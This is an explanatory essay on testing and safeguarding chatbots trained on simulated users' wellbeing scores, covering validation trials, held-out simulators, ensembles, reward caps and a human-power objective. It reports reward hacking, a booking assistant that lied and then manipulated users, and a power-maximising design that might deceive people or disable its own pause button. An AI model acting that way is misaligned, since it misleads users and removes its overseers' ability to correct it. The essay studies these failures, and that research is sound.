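### A test for a simulated score

Such a check would compare the gain the simulator predicts with the gain real people get:

1. Predict. The developer chooses the people, the outcome and the follow-up period, such as lonely adults' life satisfaction after three weeks. The simulator then has to predict that outcome under the untrained AI, and the developer compares its predictions with real results.
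2. Train. The developer trains the AI on the simulated score, saves copies along the way and records how much the simulator says each copy will improve the outcome.
3. Measure. Researchers randomly assign real people to the untrained AI or one of the copies, and follow everyone up without telling them which they had.
4. Compare. The researchers set the real gain beside the predicted one, on average and for groups the developer named in advance, such as people with severe depression.
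5. Repeat. After further training, new people test the new copy.

The results might look like this, with invented gains over the untrained AI in standard deviations.

| Updates | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The last hundred updates made people worse off while the predicted benefit rose. A developer who tested only the final copy would miss this and might release it, because it was still slightly better than the untrained AI. It would be sensible to release the copy from update 200 instead, and to stop training on this score until someone finds out what went wrong.

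The score should fail if the real outcome falls while the score rises, or if the real gain is smaller than a minimum set beforehand. It should also fail if a group named in advance gets worse, even when the average improves. Under Prentice's test, it should fail if, among people who finish a conversation with the same score, those who talked to the newly trained AI do worse weeks later than those who didn't. If the results are too uncertain to tell, the score should not count as passing.

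The test is expensive because reliably detecting the fall from 0.20 to 0.08 would take about 1,100 people per group, or 4,400 for the untrained AI and three copies. That is twice the size of the larger British trials of chatbots, but far fewer people than might use the product. A developer can't run the test after every update, but could run it before a release and whenever the simulated score has risen by more than a fixed amount.

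Suh and colleagues have come closest to running such a test. On a 100-point scale, training raised the reward by 20 points with the plain role-playing simulator and by 22 with the one fitted to real users' messages. From those gains alone, a developer would have thought the two simulators about equally useful, but only the second produced an assistant that people clearly preferred to the untrained one. The comparison covered one round of training and people's immediate preferences, so the follow-up and the repetition, which matter most for wellbeing, still need to be tested.

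### Simulators the AI has not trained with

A developer can use cheaper safeguards between trials on people. The simplest is to test the AI on a simulator that was not used in its training. If the AI has learned to exploit the training simulator's mistakes, it should do worse on one that makes different mistakes.

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with several simulated users. Scores are out of 100 and can be compared only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please.

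| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator, built from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look the same when tested with the plain role-player. When tested with the second fitted simulator, which neither had trained with, they differ by almost ten points, in favor of the assistant that people preferred. In a similar comparison, the gap also grew as conversations got longer. Suh and colleagues suggest that testing across simulators could be a practical substitute for testing on people.

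Testing on an unfamiliar simulator can replace only part of a test with people. With the second fitted simulator, the assistant trained with the plain role-player also scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but it did not come out ahead with people. The tasks differed too, since the people were all writing something. The language models that had supplied the training reward also graded these conversations, so a new simulator could not reveal mistakes in the grading. Tests on unfamiliar simulators can therefore help a developer choose between two trained systems, but they don't establish that either is better than an untrained one.

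Huang and colleagues tested their therapy chatbot with unfamiliar simulated patients and found that it improved even on the two skills they had left out of the reward. Other language models also rated the trained version as better. When the researchers added therapy jargon or extra words to replies, the scores did not rise. It is good practice to guess which tricks might fool a scorer and then test them.

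These tests need little more than computing time, but they become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best with the unfamiliar simulator has selected for that simulator's errors too.

### Training with several simulators

A developer can also use several simulators during training and reward the AI according to the worst result. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in simulator $i$, training looks for

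$$\max_\pi\ \min_i\ J_i(\pi)$$

Suppose two of three simulators give a score of 95 to the badly timed joke that a real person would have hated, the third gives it 30, and all three give an ordinary reply 70. The joke averages 73.3, so an AI trained on the average score would still tell it, but an AI trained on the lowest score would choose the ordinary reply because the joke's lowest score is 30.

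A milder method subtracts a penalty when the simulators disagree:

$$r = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{SD}$$

The joke's scores have a standard deviation of about 31. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its reward falls to 58, again below the ordinary reply's. The developer can apply the penalty at every turn, which discourages the AI from steering a conversation toward situations where the simulators' predictions are uncertain. The possible remedies Suh and colleagues list include using simulators that account for their own uncertainty, retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, and starting short simulated exchanges partway through real conversations.

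The best evidence for both methods comes from studies that used several reward models, not several simulated people. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) used a gold model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had, and found that taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement greatly reduced over-optimisation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors. Simulated people would probably have this problem too. If three language models all play over-cooperative patients, their scores will agree, and neither method will penalise an AI that never learns to draw out a reserved patient.

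Using several simulators multiplies the cost of training. It may also make the AI too cautious, because the worst score will often come from the simulator that is hardest to please, and *RLVER*'s harsher simulator produced a worse chatbot than the ordinary one. Penalising disagreement between simulators creates a less obvious problem. Simulators are likely to disagree most about unusual people, such as a widower who jokes about his wife's death, so an AI that loses points for disagreement would have a reason to change the subject.

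### Target ranges

A wellbeing score could have a target, as blood glucose does, with the reward rising up to a value $c$ and then staying the same:

$$r = \min(\text{score},\ c)$$

Stopping at a target score should prevent much of the damage from over-optimisation, since most of it comes late. In the stroke example, the carer who moves one hour from restoring to soothing reaches a score of 9.35, and the man's wellbeing is still 8.45. If the target were 9.35, she would have no reason to continue to the maximum score, where his wellbeing is 6.

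But the carer would have no reason to avoid ten hours of soothing, which leaves his wellbeing at about 3.2. Every split with six or more hours of soothing scores at least 9.35, and a target makes all these splits equally good to her. The developer therefore also needs a way to choose between them. Laidlaw and colleagues' method of keeping the AI close to ordinary care would work, because it would favour the split nearest to what carers already do.

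Choosing the target score requires data about real people. If the target is too low, the AI stops trying while it could still help, and if the target is too high, it has no effect. A single target may also not suit everyone, since some people rate everything high and would reach it while still unwell.

### Limits on deception and dependence

Some behaviour should be off limits however much it raises the score. One way to enforce this is to give any conversation that contains a violation the lowest possible reward, whatever else happens in it. A small penalty isn't enough, because a violation can raise the score by more than the penalty takes away.

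Even a small penalty can reduce safety failures. When Huang and colleagues removed theirs, the failure rate after training rose from 13% to 43%, slightly above the untrained chatbot's 38%. Their list of failures covers crises, abuse, medical advice and difficulty with everyday functioning, but not lying to patients or making them dependent on the chatbot.

A developer could enforce some rules against deception quite easily. For example, a filter could catch most promises that a program can't keep, such as the offer by *RLVER*'s chatbot to "grab a bite later". Subtler manipulation is harder to stop. Williams and colleagues found that their filtered booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of their bookings. A rule against deception suits Ruth, who asked people never to lie to her, but it would deny a comforting lie to a resident with dementia who would have wanted one.

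Dependence is harder to limit because it rarely shows in a single reply. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to tell him once that the other person is probably busy. But after several weeks, the repeated reassurance has kept him from looking honestly at the situation, even though no single answer was wrong. Anderson and colleagues propose watching for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or questions to the AI about ordinary decisions. The AI would then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

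This requires the system to remember people's conversations, and it will sometimes raise a false alarm. A blind man who asks an AI to read his post every morning depends on it in a healthy way, but a limit based only on use would treat him like someone who has stopped talking to his friends.

### Recalibration from follow-up reports

None of these safeguards measures how real users are doing. The most direct way to find out is to ask them, with their consent, days or weeks after a conversation, and to correct the score when its predictions are poor. If the simulator predicted that people who received constant reassurance would be doing well and they were not, the developer could lower the score for such conversations and retrain the AI.

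Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-up reports to evaluate a system first, and to train it only once researchers have validated them. They suggest training a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation so far. This would ease the problem of deciding which reply deserves the credit. If $\Phi(s_t)$ is the predicted outcome before a reply and $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ the prediction after it, the reply earns the difference:

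$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A reply that raises the predicted wellbeing score from 60 to 66 earns 6 points. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so the AI gains nothing by adding pleasant messages that leave the prediction unchanged. But the method only divides credit among the replies, so if the predictions are wrong, the AI will learn the wrong behavior faster.

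The score can also be wrong because the users who answer the questionnaire differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users improve by 2 points and 100 get worse by 30, an average loss of 1.2 points. If a quarter of the first group and a twentieth of the second answer, the developer receives responses from 225 people who improved and 5 who got worse, and calculates an average gain of 1.3 points. Paying a random sample to answer, as Luettgau and colleagues in effect did, is more expensive but much safer than relying on volunteers.

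Follow-up reports can also become a target. An AI trained on them might remind people of their progress shortly before the questionnaire arrives. The developer should therefore keep some reports out of training as an independent check. Users who consent should also know that the company is training on an estimate of their wellbeing. Medicine has been poor at this kind of openness. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that effectively explained how participants were told that the trial used a surrogate outcome.

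### Rewarding human power instead

A more radical answer is to stop scoring wellbeing. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals. The AI does not need to know which goals they have. For person $h$ in situation $s$, the measure is

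$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $g$ runs over all the goals the person might have and $V_h(s,g)$ is the chance that the person would achieve $g$ by trying. The calculation allows for people's mistakes and limited information. The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, so reliable options count for more than uncertain ones.

With $\zeta = 2$, a nursing-home resident who could certainly reach any of four goals has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If her chance of reaching each were only 50%, the squared chances would sum to $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and her power would be 0 bits. A reliable wheelchair could therefore raise her power as much as a longer list of activities.

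To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$U(s) = -\left(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\right)^{\eta}$$

With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person's last choice. Suppose two residents have 1 bit each, so the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If the AI took away one resident's only choice, her term would rise to 1. The other resident's term can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so the sum would stay above 1 and the result would always be worse. The AI adds up $U$ over time, giving the near future more weight. To guard against over-optimisation, it favours good actions but doesn't always take the one with the highest value. The other constant, $\eta$, is slightly above 1, which discourages the AI from trading people's power now for power later.

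Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid where a locked door separates a simulated person from part of the space. The AI had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This clearly demonstrates the principle, but the grid is much simpler than a real care setting such as a nursing home.

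For Ruth, the measure has an advantage over a questionnaire, because a forged postcard makes her happier without letting her do anything new, whereas the truth might allow her to write to her son or go back to her friends. But the measure doesn't always reward honesty. Heitzig and Potham admit that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. It might also disable its own pause button if it judged that it was very helpful. Preventing people from becoming dependent on the AI would require an addition, such as making it plan for a small chance that it will break down.

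The measure also leaves out how people feel. A sedative that relieved a dying woman's pain but halved the number of goals she could reach would lower the measure by one bit, and her relief would count only if it helped her achieve something. The measure also weights all goals equally, so being able to choose among twenty breakfast cereals adds more than being able to see one's son. The AI still needs a model of the world to estimate what people can achieve. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and lead to wishful thinking, which is much the same danger that an inaccurate simulator poses.

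### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson and colleagues keep wellbeing as the aim but would let adults decide whether an AI pursues it. Companies would leave the ordinary chatbot unchanged and add a separate mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the AI disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals. Companies would have to disclose what each mode is trained to achieve and repeat their wellbeing tests after every major update.

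One objection is that following people for weeks is impractical and invades their privacy. For example, a company has to ask someone about their marriage to find out whether its chatbot has improved it. Anderson and colleagues agree that the measurements are difficult, and want them to be voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They add that companies already train on engagement and similar signals, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking. This is a fair answer to the claim that doing nothing is safer, but the practical difficulty remains, because the effects are small and a company that collects little data from a few volunteers may not detect them.

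The other main objection is paternalism, since any definition of wellbeing includes values that some users reject. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to overrule the AI or switch back. They concede that defaults and labels can still push people towards a choice, and they want outsiders to audit these too.

The reply is convincing for people who know what they want from the mode, but the safeguards against paternalism also make the mode less effective. A man whose chatbot is flattering him into a quarrel with his sister is unlikely to switch on a coach. If he switched it on last month, he can switch it off tonight, when he is angriest. The company could let users choose a delay, so that switching the coach off takes effect the next morning. That would respect the decision he made when he was calm, though he might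 reasonably resent the delay at the time.

### Whether a simulated sufferer could be harmed

Several of these remedies depend on more faithful simulations of people in distress, which raises the question of whether a simulated person could suffer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm done to conscious beings inside a computer's own simulations. Thomas Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. A language model that writes an upset office worker's lines is not obviously conscious, and making the lines more realistic need not make it so. But if such characters could suffer, training would harm them by exposing thousands of them to an AI that has not yet learned to help. Rewarding good conduct requires modeling only what people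 say and do, so a developer unsure about this could avoid trying to reproduce what goes on inside them.
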